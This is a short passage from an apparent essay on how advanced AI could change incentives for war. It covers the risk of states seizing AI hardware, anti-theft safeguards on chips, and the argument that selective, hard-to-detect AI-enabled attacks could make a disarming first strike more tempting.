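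This threatens peace within countries more directly than peace between nuclear powers, since a nuclear strike on China would destroy much of what the attacker wanted to capture. The owners of AI hardware could also make it useless to anyone who stole it, as Plan A proposes for its chips.

A strike that disarmed China without ruining it would be more tempting. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that an attack using advanced AI could be far more selective than a nuclear one and much harder to detect, so leaders might be less reluctant to order it. Eisenhower's objection to winning a continent of ruins would no longer apply if the country were left intact, and the attacker could still seize its machines.
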